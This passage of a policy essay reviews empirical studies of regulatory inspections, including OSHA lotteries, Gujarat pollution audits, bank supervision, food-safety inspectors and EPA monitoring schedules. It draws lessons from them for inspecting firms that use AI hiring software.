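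The models used about two dozen kinds of information, including past injuries, hours worked, industry, earlier complaints and how promptly the firm paid its bills. Inspecting the workplaces with the largest predicted benefit would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's own lists did. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, and a regulator can make that simpler forecast without first assigning inspections at random. A later article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. The gain did not depend on hindsight, because models trained only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 also worked on those from 2007 to 2010.

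It is still an estimate of what might have happened, since OSHA did not use these rankings. The estimated gain also depends on the algorithm. An earlier conference version of *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used a different one and found that better targeting would prevent 66% more injuries, not 100%.

All of these forecasts rely on employers' injury reports. OSHA audits a random sample of the reports and has found little misreporting, but smaller employers are less likely to report injuries, and employers of every size are less likely to report minor ones. According to The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully despite high rates. It also misses dangerous firms whose rates look low because they report inaccurately or because nobody has been seriously hurt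 yet.

### More than twice the visits, but little less pollution

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants often exceeded strict pollution limits. The regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity, but it had too few staff to inspect as often as the rules required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested what would happen if the regulator had more staff, and an earlier version (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment in detail. The researchers randomly chose half of 960 plants with high potential to pollute for extra inspections over about two years. New teams, each with an engineer and a scientist, received a random list of these plants every morning.

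Inspectors visited the ordinary plants 1.40 times a year on average, and the plants assigned extra inspections 3.24 times. The extra visits more than doubled the number of citations for breaking pollution limits. At the end of the experiment, independent teams, mostly from university engineering departments, measured pollution at both groups of plants. The regulator had agreed not to use the results for enforcement. In the ordinary group, 61% of readings were within the limit. The extra visits raised this by 3.6 percentage points, which was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.087). Average pollution fell by an amount that chance could easily explain.

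The extra visits mostly caught plants whose violations were usually too small to draw costly penalties. The regulator reserved those largely for plants that exceeded a limit by a factor of five or more. In the first year it found 35 such plants in the group with extra inspections and 33 in the other group, so more than doubling the visits turned up almost no more of them. The small improvement seems to have come from plants just over the limit, which could comply by cleaning up a little.

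To compare random visits with the regulator's own choices, the 2018 paper adds a mathematical model of how the regulator picks plants and how the plants respond. In simulations, an inspection the regulator chose led to three times as much pollution control as a random one. The experiment did not measure this difference directly, because it had no group in which the regulator chose where to make the same number of extra visits. The regulator did concentrate its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of all plants got less than one. According to Duflo and colleagues, the regulator's information was still poor, so better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

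A second experiment in Gujarat changed the quality of the regulator's information about pollution instead of the number of government visits. Many plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of readings under this system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Some auditors charged as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements would have cost, so some probably never took any.

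The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system in which plants could not choose their auditor and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Another team returned without notice to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants that polluted most. Auditors who worked at both groups of plants reported more truthfully at those under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

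Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. A regulator that copies the random assignment but leaves out the re-checks might see a much smaller benefit. At plants that received both better audits and extra inspections, pollution fell by less than the two separate effects combined, perhaps because the audits revealed little that the regulator's inspectors hadn't already found. The IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a summary from a research centre that supported the work, reports that Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines based on the findings.

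### Why more visits worked in one place and barely in the other

OSHA and Gujarat both assigned inspections at random, but from very different lists. Workplaces on OSHA's first list averaged 12.8 injuries leading to absence, lighter duties or a transfer per 100 full-time workers a year, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces. OSHA therefore targeted dangerous workplaces first, then chose among them at random. Gujarat's extra teams went to a cross-section of plants in polluting industries, while the regulator's own staff were already visiting the worst offenders many times a year.

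The inspectors also differed in what they could see. A missing machine guard is easy to spot, but pollution in Gujarat varied from day to day, and inspectors needed a sample and a laboratory test to establish a violation. They often left without taking a sample. Plants in the extra-inspection group were visited more than three times a year, yet only about 59% of them had a pollution reading on record over nearly two years, compared with 38% of the other plants. Many of the added visits therefore had almost no chance of proving a violation.

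The size of the penalty is another possible explanation under the deterrence condition. Gujarat more than doubled the inspection rate, but the fine for a plant moderately over the limit remained close to zero. OSHA's record complicates this explanation because its fines are also small. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) puts the average at roughly $5,000. Fewer than 1% of workplaces are inspected each year, so a typical employer certain to receive that fine if inspected would expect to lose less than $50 a year. With an expected loss that small, the threat of a fine alone can hardly explain a fall in injuries.

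A more likely explanation is that the inspector points out a hazard and orders the employer to fix it, and the employer then benefits from having fewer injured workers to compensate and replace. Watson's results fit this explanation. Plants that received low fines after a surprise inspection grew their employment by about 5% relative to similar plants that received none, while plants with high fines were more likely to close. Watson did not assign the fines at random, so unknown differences between the plants could explain some of these results. But employers could plausibly have overlooked safety measures that would have paid for themselves, whereas a pollution control such as a filter that keeps dye out of a river saves the factory no money.

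Two further trials suggest how much it matters what is being inspected. In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022) divided all 1,348 health facilities in three Kenyan counties into 273 local markets and chose at random which markets would get the new inspections. Inspectors checked patient-safety measures, then recommended closure or set a timetable for improvements. Compliance rose at public and private facilities, with a larger rise at private ones.

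Norway's labour inspectorate tested inspections of home-care services in a trial, checking matters much harder to see than a missing machine guard, such as how the work was organized and the strain it put on staff. *Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk factors?* describes one arm of the trial, in which inspectors visited each service once, used a standard checklist, and followed up on violations. *Emotional dissonance and mental health among home-care workers* reports no notable difference from the control group in these working conditions or in workers' self-reported health. Few workers answered the surveys, so the trial may have missed a small effect. Still, the result is discouraging for AI, because whether a manager really reviews job applications is closer to the organization of work than to a missing machine guard.

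### Which of these conditions hold for AI

A regulator of hiring software would struggle to draw up a list like OSHA's. OSHA could rank workplaces because the law made employers log their injuries and a yearly survey collected the totals. Applicants rarely find out that they were wrongly rejected, so a similar register for hiring software would stay nearly empty, and the machine-learning method would have almost no records of past harm to train on. The regulator could ask deployers for indirect signs of trouble, such as pass rates for men and women, or the share of red-scored applications that a manager rejected within two seconds. But the firms with the worst practices may also keep the worst logs, and they would then look safe, like dangerous workplaces that report few injuries.

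Measurement is more promising, provided that the inspector opens the software. A decision log holds thousands of dated readings, while a Gujarat inspector had one sample at best. An inspector who interviews Tilbrook's personnel manager but leaves without the log has measured nothing, like many inspectors in Gujarat. However, the log is a poor measure of whether inspections work, because an inspection can change what gets recorded, as it could with injury logs in California. If a visit leads Tilbrook to record every time a manager overrules the tool, recorded errors will rise even if the tool improves.

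An employer's incentive to fix what an inspector finds depends on the violation. If the tool misreads foreign qualifications, Tilbrook is losing good drivers and may be glad to hear about it. It has no such reason to welcome an order to review every red-scored application, which would cost it €20,000 a year in managers' time. If an employer is skipping those reviews, a visit without a penalty is likely to achieve little. Visits would probably also achieve little if the regulator fined only notorious cases, because an ordinary employer could then skip the reviews as safely as a plant in Gujarat could exceed the limit by half.

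The auditor trial's results may be the easiest of these to apply. A bias audit tests whether a tool's results differ between groups such as sexes or races. An employer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. A regulator could instead assign the auditor, set the fee and have a second team repeat one audit in five. Repeating an audit would be cheaper than in Gujarat, because a tool's past decisions stay the same while a chimney's emissions vary. But the second team would have to start from a fresh export of the live log rather than the employer's own file.

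A regulator could also choose at random which employers to inspect. Suppose managers really review the red-scored applications at 20% of employers, and the regulator hopes a visit will raise this to 30%. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, assuming one yes-or-no result per employer, a trial would need about 290 employers in each group. If visits raised compliance only from 61% to 64.6%, as in Gujarat, it would need about 2,800 in each. Someone other than the inspectors would have to measure the results in both groups, for instance by asking managers about details in applications they had supposedly read.

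Shared vendors would complicate such a trial. If an inspector finds a flaw at Tilbrook and the vendor corrects it for every customer, the uninspected employers improve too, and the visit appears to have made no difference. Assigning connected firms as a group, as the Kenyan trial did with local markets, would normally solve this. But an industry with five vendors has only five groups, too few for random assignment to show much. The trial would do better to measure what each employer controls for itself, such as the cut-off score and the time managers spend on the reds.

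## What happened when inspections of banks and workplaces rose or fell

A trial can add inspections at some firms, but no regulator would let researchers shut down most supervision in five states for two years. In 1983, an office move had nearly that effect on savings institutions in the southern United States. Economists call a study of such a case a natural experiment, because it compares inspected and uninspected firms using an outside event instead of a researcher's assignment. The event can also be a rule that treats nearly identical firms differently, such as a size limit above which regulators examine banks more often. A natural experiment gives less certain results than random assignment, because something else may have changed at the same time, but it can cover a whole region for years.

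### Two field agents for almost 500 institutions

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly for family homes. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The one responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, a few months after its board in Washington approved the plan. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) used the move to measure how much supervision had been limiting risk-taking. A 2018 draft by Kandrac and Schlusche reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field agents, and they had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. In the later years of the thrift crisis, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

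The district also had examiners, who worked for the board in Washington and checked the thrifts' books against the rules. Supervisors, who had more freedom, visited thrifts, judged the quality of the loans and the managers, and pressed directors to correct problems. Fewer examiners than supervisors left, but examinations per thrift still fell by 28%. That figure leaves out much of the decline, because many examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days, and 43% of the district's examiners were trainees in 1984, compared with 22% across all districts.

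Kandrac and Schlusche compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same federal rules. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unaffected firms from the change at affected ones. For example, if risky investments rose from 10% to 15% of assets in the district and from 8% to 9.5% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have continued to move in parallel without the relocation.

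The real estimate also averaged about 3.5 points for investments such as loans on commercial property or to developers. The gap kept widening and passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts' official capital averaged only about 3.5% of their assets at the time, so modest losses on the extra loans could have made many thrifts insolvent.

Evidence from outside Texas and Louisiana, which depended on oil, suggests that falling oil prices do not explain the increase in risk. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also increased their risky investments by about 5 points relative to thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Kandrac and Schlusche found no similar rise at commercial banks in the district that resembled the thrifts and faced the same local economy but had other supervisors.

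Early in 1986 the other eleven districts lent the region 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 number, enforcement actions rose by 76%, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visiting staff arrived. They had not dealt with these thrifts before, which suggests that inspectors don't need years of contact with a firm to influence it. But they already knew the business, and a new AI inspectorate would have no similar group of experienced inspectors to borrow.

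The damage lasted longer than the staff shortage. Kandrac and Schlusche (2019) report in their slides that, from 1983 to 1990, resolving failed thrifts in the Dallas district cost an average of 80.7% of their assets, compared with 35.7% in Topeka, the next-worst district, and 15.5% for failed commercial banks in the Dallas district. Part of the cost arose because officials took longer to close thrifts that were already insolvent. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), the researchers attributed about 24 additional failures, which cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion, to the lack of supervision.

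This is strong evidence that supervision as a whole matters, but it doesn't isolate deterrence. The thrifts lost both the threat of a visit, which is general deterrence, and the corrections that supervisors would have demanded after one. Much of the risky lending was also legal, because Congress had recently opened these markets to thrifts. The study is therefore better evidence of how managers use their discretion when supervisors are absent than of how often they break a clear rule. This is still relevant to AI, because a firm has some discretion over what counts as meaningful human review and may interpret the duty more loosely if nobody is likely to check.

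### More frequent visits, and visits without warning

Regulators more often have to choose between visiting every 12 months and every 18 than cope with losing nearly all their field staff at once. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) studied the size limit below which healthy US banks qualify for the longer interval. It used a regression discontinuity, comparing banks just above the limit with banks just below it, which are much alike but get different numbers of examinations. The limit rose from $250 million to $500 million in assets in 2006, so a sound bank with $400 million needed an examination every 12 months in 2005 but could qualify for the 18-month interval a year later. This change helps to separate the effect of examinations from anything else that might change when a bank reaches a particular size.

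Shortening the interval by 100 days, roughly the jump at the limit, raised the return on shareholders' equity by 1.68 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. It cut the share of non-performing loans, which borrowers have stopped paying or are unlikely to pay in full, by 0.64 points, compared with an average of about 1%. The effect on loans is surprisingly large for a change of about three months, so its direction is probably more reliable than its size. The estimates apply only to banks near the asset limits in force from 1994 to 2012, which never exceeded $500 million, so they may not hold for much larger banks.

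The results reflect specific deterrence and help from examiners, who explain a bank's weaknesses to its managers. They may also arise because the bank knows another visit is coming soon. The study design can't separate these causes, and it doesn't measure the effect on other banks.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, instead used a bank's size rank within its region. The largest banks in a region get more attention from supervisors than banks of the same size that rank lower in other regions. The top-ranked banks held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. Both this study and Rezende and Wu's suggest that closer supervision need not hurt a bank's business, though only Rezende and Wu found a gain in profitability.

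Both studies concern banks that know an examiner will come. The Bank of Italy also makes unannounced visits. Each year it draws up a group of eligible banks, and an unpublished computer procedure ranks them and selects which ones to inspect. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, compared inspected mutual banks, which are mostly small local lenders, with eligible ones that the procedure had not selected. They argue that the selection was effectively random, because the two groups looked alike and had followed similar trends. They could not fully check this because they did not have the ranking of the uninspected banks.

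After an inspection, banks increased their stock of loans classified as non-performing by about 3.6% and their provisions, the money they set aside for losses, by 3.8%. Almost all of this happened within one quarter. These banks had been reporting their lending to the supervisor every month, so inspectors found problems during the visits that the reports had not revealed. Total lending fell by 2.3%, entirely because banks lent less to struggling borrowers, and recovered after seven quarters. Board members became more likely to leave, and inspected banks hired more people for their control departments. These last two changes are better evidence of specific deterrence than the reclassified loans, since an inspector can order a bank to reclassify a loan without changing how it will behave next time.

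Reported bad loans rose after visits in Italy but fell with more frequent examinations in the United States. This is probably because a visit first makes a bank admit to bad loans it already has, and regular visits may later discourage it from making new ones. A rise in reported problems just after a visit may only mean that the reporting has become more accurate, as with injury logs.

### Visits compared with remote supervision

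When COVID-19 kept bank examiners at home, researchers could test whether examinations work as well from a distance. Shin (2022), in *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, compared banks far from their supervisor's field office with banks close to it. Supervisors had different amounts of "soft information" about the two groups, meaning knowledge that comes from contact with people rather than from a balance sheet. After examinations went off-site, the distant banks moved into riskier assets and prepared less cautiously for loan losses.

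Shin concludes that on-site examination plays a vital role, but the study's design supports a narrower claim. Nearby banks lost their visits too, so the comparison shows which group responded more, not how much risk the loss of visits caused overall. Distant banks may also serve different local economies, and the pandemic did not affect every place equally. As with the thrifts, supervision changed across the industry, so the study can't separate the effect of banks no longer fearing a visit from the effect of examiners no longer correcting problems after one.

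A European Central Bank study, *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, 2026), offers a more direct comparison. It followed 81 large banks in the euro area from 2020 to 2024. Inspectors visited 22 of them for up to three months each. Supervisors put another 15 through a "targeted review", a desk exercise that compared banks' practices, and 44 had neither. The study tracked each bank's coverage ratio, its provisions for commercial property loans divided by its non-performing commercial property loans. A higher ratio means the bank is better prepared for losses.

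| | On-site inspection | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective measures per bank | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Share of measures rated high or very high in severity | 60% | 28% |
| Average change in coverage ratio, relative to the 44 other banks | +12 points | +3.5 points, not reliably different from zero |
| Largest change | about +20 points, after six quarters | about +12 points, after two quarters |
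| Duration | about nine quarters | two quarters |

The inspections had an effect from the quarter they started, before any final report. Some banks began fixing problems as soon as inspectors explained at the opening meeting what they would examine. The gain then grew as formal demands and deadlines followed. The desk reviews produced a quick response that soon disappeared.

This contrast does not establish that the visits themselves made the difference. Supervisors chose the banks by risk, and Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not definitive causal effects. More importantly, the banks that received visits also received nearly three times as many demands, and more of those demands were severe and directly concerned provisions. The effect might have lasted just as long if supervisors had sent the same demands after a desk review. But inspectors may have been able to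 justify tougher demands only because they had examined the loans in person. The study measures the effect on the banks that supervisors dealt with, and some of that effect is banks obeying orders to set more money aside.

Remote supervision seems to work better in Brazil, where the central bank uses software to monitor banks' reports continuously for signs of trouble. Supervisors then take up the problems with the bank. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, found that these interventions raised banks' reported non-performing loans and provisions by about 20%. Banks also cut credit to weaker borrowers by about 5% relative to stronger ones. The interventions were private and did not require banks to raise capital, so neither bad publicity nor a capital shortage explains the response well. The effect came mainly from cases of suspected rule-breaking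 rather than inconsistencies in reports.

The Brazilian interventions may have had more force than the European review because they responded to a specific concern about one bank, while the review compared practices across many banks. Brazilian banks also get an on-site inspection every one to three years, so a bank that explains away a query by email may have to defend its answer in person later. The study is therefore evidence for remote checks as an addition to visits, not as a replacement. Supervisors did not choose their targets at random, though Degryse and colleagues found similar results when they compared banks with similar characteristics.

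Such monitoring also depends on regular data. Banks already file regular reports that software can compare over time, but an employer like Tilbrook files no such reports about its hiring tool. Even if it did, the Italian experience suggests that a regulator would still need some visits to check the figures.

### Workplaces just above an injury cutoff

Evidence from workplaces is more relevant to ordinary rule-breaking than evidence about bank lending. OSHA's targeting programme, the source of the lotteries described earlier, also used cutoffs. In one cycle, a workplace went on the first list if it had more than 15 injuries that led to absence, lighter duties or a transfer per 100 full-time workers. Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is hardly more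 dangerous than one with a rate of 14.9, but it was considerably more likely to be inspected.

Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection under the programme by only 22.7 percentage points, because OSHA lacked the staff to visit every workplace on the list. Li and Singleton therefore divided the difference in later injuries by the difference in inspections. For example, a gap of about 0.4 injuries per 100 workers at the cutoff would imply that an inspection reduced injuries by 0.4 / 0.227, or about 1.8 per 100 workers. They estimated a reduction of 1.79, or 20%. Workplaces on both sides of the cutoff had already received a letter warning them that their injury rate was high, so the estimate is the effect of an inspection beyond that of the letter.

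The fall appeared only in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle, and mostly in manufacturing. Li and Singleton found no clear effect on the narrower rate of injuries that keep workers at home. In their lottery study, Johnson, Levine and Toffel found a 9% fall in those injuries over five years. The cutoff comparison covers only workplaces near the cutoff, while the lottery covered every workplace on a list, which may explain part of the disagreement. The cutoff result is also fragile, because the effect was small and not statistically significant when Li and Singleton used only the 2007 data, as Peto and colleagues had done in their non-randomized comparison.

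Employers reported the injuries themselves, so inspected firms might simply have reported fewer of them. Li and Singleton found little sign of this. Among workplaces that OSHA inspected again within a year, inspectors cited 0.32% of those above the cutoff and 0.35% of those below it for recordkeeping violations. This design measures specific deterrence, including the effect of whatever the inspector taught the employer. It almost inevitably misses general deterrence, because if the threat of inspection made every workplace in the country safer, those on both sides of the cutoff would improve together.

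### Who else learns from an inspection

General deterrence matters more for an agency that reaches fewer than 1% of workplaces in a year. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) used OSHA's lotteries to look for it. Firms with many dangerous sites had more of them inspected, so the researchers calculated how many inspections each firm could expect. For example, a firm with one site in an area where OSHA selected 25% of the listed sites and another in an area where it selected 75% could expect one selection. Whether the firm got none, one or two was chance, and the researchers used this random variation to measure how inspections affected the firm's other workplaces.

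Each inspection reduced the rate of injuries causing absence at the firm's other sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. Head offices had a reason to warn their other sites, because OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat offence if it has cited another site of the same firm for the same thing within three years. The estimates also suggested a small fall at unrelated firms nearby, but none came close to statistical significance, even for firms in the same industry and postal area.

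Publicity had a very different effect. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases to local newspapers and trade journals when the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared inspections with fines just above and just below these cutoffs. OSHA had not announced the policy, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine below the cutoff. Johnson measured later compliance using only inspections that OSHA had planned for other reasons, excluding those that followed complaints or accidents.

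After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's fine, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, according to Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020). The press release appeared to have a larger effect than an inspection, which earlier research found cuts violations by up to 48% at the inspected workplace. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release.

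There are two reasons to be cautious about that number. First, a fine just above the limit raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, so Johnson had to scale up a much smaller observed difference to estimate the effect of a release, which also scaled up any error. Second, the total depends on how many employers a release reaches. In slides from 2022, Johnson reported effects up to 50 kilometres away, with employers in that area improving 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. If there were 280 such employers, one release would equal 210 inspections, but with 100 employers it would equal 75. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a more conservative figure of at least 40. Even 40 would be a large effect for one press release, but each release requires an inspection, and only about 1% of inspections led to fines above the limit.

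Neighbours react strongly to a press release but hardly react to an inspection, perhaps because most employers never hear about an ordinary inspection next door. Nearly all the lottery inspections took place before the 2009 policy, and few would have led to a fine large enough for newspapers to report. The studies also measured different outcomes, and violations can fall a good deal without a detectable fall in injuries. Johnson's draft cites work by Shimshack and Ward (2005) that fits the idea that inspections affect other employers only if those employers hear about them. It found that environmental inspections reduced violations across a state if they ended in a fine, but had no detectable effect on other plants if they didn't.

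Firms can also learn of regulators' actions without press coverage. In Brazil, Degryse and colleagues found that banks changed their risk reporting after supervisors had privately intervened at another bank in the same municipality. They compare this with a study of television licence inspectors by Rincke and Traxler (2011), in which every three households forced to register led one more to register unprompted, evidently because neighbours talked to each other. Bankers in one town may also talk, while the managers of two unrelated factories may have less contact or less reason to discuss a visit.

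For AI, this makes a regulator's choice of what to publish after a visit important. If an inspector privately orders Tilbrook to review its rejections properly, the order may well reach Tilbrook's other depots through head office. But competitors and other customers of the same software vendor may never learn of it unless the regulator or the vendor tells them. If the regulator published a notice that named the tool, described what the inspector found in the log and stated the fine, all of them would have a reason to check their own settings.

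Publicity might still work less well for hiring than it did for workplace safety. Johnson found improvements only in areas where unions were strong, probably because workers could use the news to demand changes, but Li and Singleton found that the effect of an actual inspection did not differ significantly between union and non-union workplaces. Rejected applicants have no union at the firm that rejected them. If Tilbrook uses algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, rates, monitors or disciplines workers, its existing drivers are in a better position because they deal with the system every day and can ask their employer whether it does what the newspaper described. A press release may therefore deter abuses in managing staff more than in hiring, which would leave hiring more dependent on direct inspection.

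## How accurate inspectors are, and how firms behave while watched

The detection rate varies in practice, although the deterrence condition treats it as fixed. Inspectors differ in how much they find, both from one another and from visit to visit, and firms change what they do while an official is in the building. The evidence comes from kitchens, banks, hospitals and air-quality monitors, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

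### The fourth visit of the day

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so that differences in inspectors' strictness or kitchens' cleanliness wouldn't distort the result. Each visit an inspector had already made that day reduced the number of violations cited by about 3%. If a visit was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time, citations fell by another 5%. An inspector therefore cites about 14% fewer violations on a fourth visit that is likely to end late than on a first visit. The places inspectors visited later in the day had slightly worse records, so the drop wasn't due to inspectors leaving cleaner kitchens for last.

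Each violation an inspector cited at one site also raised citations at the next by 1.5%. A site that had clearly got worse since its last inspection raised them by 8%, while one that had improved had no detectable effect. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors miss violations but don't invent them, so they interpret the extra citations as real violations that the inspector would otherwise have missed. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if regulators could double the effect of a bad previous site and remove the effects of the daily schedule.

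An inspector of AI can avoid some of this by exporting records to study later. A food inspector has to judge the kitchen before leaving it, but an inspector who has exported Tilbrook's decision log can read the rejected applications the next morning.

### Two inspectors in one kitchen

Which inspector comes matters more than when. In a randomized trial in King County, which includes Seattle, half of the county's food inspectors spent one day a week for four months visiting businesses in pairs (Ho 2017, *Does Peer Review Work?*). The two inspectors scored the same kitchen separately, then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that the disagreements concerned major items in the health code and arose even when both inspectors agreed about the risks to food.

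The figure may make inspectors seem less consistent than they are, because they score many items on each visit. If they scored 25 items and had an independent 3.6% chance of differing on each, 60% of their joint visits would include at least one difference. But a difference on one major item can change a restaurant's score.

The county used the disagreements to write guidance and train the paired inspectors at weekly sessions. Ho then compared over 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups made alone. Inspectors in the peer-review group cited 17% to 19% more violations and were more consistent with one another, although Ho and Elias note that substantial differences remained. The trial can't separate the effect of the paired visits from that of the training, and more citations don't necessarily mean more accurate inspections. If the extra citations were correct, the same improvement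 would raise a detection rate of 50% to about 59%, which would deter violations as much as making 18% more visits would. King County now requires peer review for all its food inspectors every month or every two months. One day a month is about 5% of an inspector's working time, but the trial didn't test whether this lighter schedule keeps the gain.

Inspectors could easily disagree as much about whether a manager's part in a rejection was "meaningful" as they do about a health code. Paired scoring would be cheaper for AI because the second inspector needn't be in the building. Two officials could separately judge the same 60 rejections from Tilbrook's log and compare their answers. A regulator could also give one log to all its inspectors to find out which are unusually lenient.

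Publicity may make inspectors more lenient. When King County began posting food-safety ratings at restaurants, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. But their citations for lesser violations did not show a similar improvement, and neither did a separate check of kitchens by outside inspectors. If a regulator publishes its findings on AI to deter other firms, as OSHA did with its press releases, its own staff may become more reluctant to report violations.

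### Checklists and rotation

Checklists cost less than paired visits, but the evidence for them is mixed. In 2005 King County gave inspectors a checklist for critical violations and left them to recall the others. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) compared citations for 15 violations that stayed the same when the county revised its code, using 95,087 inspections from before and after the change. The checklist had no appreciable effect, but citations changed markedly when the county made a violation more prominent.

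Florida had more success with handheld computers, which most of its restaurant inspectors began to use in early 2004. The device replaced a paper form of 55 broad categories with a list of about 1,000 specific violations, explained each one and let inspectors look up past reports. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) found that inspectors cited about 11% more violations in a restaurant's first electronic inspection than in its last paper one. Restaurants hadn't expected the device, so the increase should reflect better detection rather than dirtier kitchens. Citations then fell by 5.4% with each further use of the device. Jin and Lee treat that decline as an upper limit on how much restaurants improved, because inspectors may also have searched less hard once they expected cleaner kitchens.

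Florida's inspectors already had a list, so the gain probably came from the added detail. In an AI inspection, a form with a box for "human review" would probably achieve little. Inspectors would know exactly where to look if they were instructed to find the hour with the most rejections and work out how many seconds the manager spent on each.

Rotating inspectors addresses a different weakness, their familiarity with the firms they inspect. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors returning to an establishment cited 11% fewer violations than inspectors new to it, even after allowing for the number of earlier inspections. US law makes state and federal examiners take turns at some banks, so a bank's next examiner can come from another agency. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these turns to compare how the two apply identical rules to the same bank. A later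 version of the paper found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse asset quality under federal examiners, which suggests that state examiners had been missing or tolerating problems.

Rotation exposed this disagreement but did not end it. A similar disagreement could arise if a labour inspectorate and a data-protection authority both examined hiring tools. Rotation also has a drawback for AI, because each new inspector has to learn how the tool works. A regulator that sends inspectors in pairs could replace one at a time, so that the other always knows the software.

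### Cleaner air on monitored days

Even accurate inspectors can observe only what a firm does during a visit. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study what happens the rest of the time. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many monitoring sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six, and it published the dates before each year began. A NASA satellite measured particles over the same places on the other days too. From 2001 to 2013, it detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days.

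Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when the same county had recently had clean air. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, and it disappeared where the EPA retired a monitor. Local governments may have helped coordinate the cutbacks, since on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

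The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer data. Of the sites that measured intermittently, 35.7% had worse air on average when the monitor was off, compared with 3.6% of the daily sites. A separate analysis of the sites that measured every sixth day, which Zou had focused on, was inconclusive, and the results did not establish deliberate evasion at any particular site. The EPA still agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to check monitors' readings against other measurements.

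A firm gains most from knowing when it will be checked if it is close to breaking a rule and can change its behaviour quickly. Both may be true of a firm that uses a hiring tool. If a regulator always visited in the first week of a hiring round, firms would soon learn to be careful that week. Continuous measurement largely removes this problem. Zou cites EPA estimates from 1993 that measuring every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. The extra cost for software should be much smaller, because a tool that already logs decisions can log every one.

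### Hospitals with inspectors in the building

People can't prepare for a surprise inspection, but they still react once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined admissions to 1,984 hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Among patients admitted in an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

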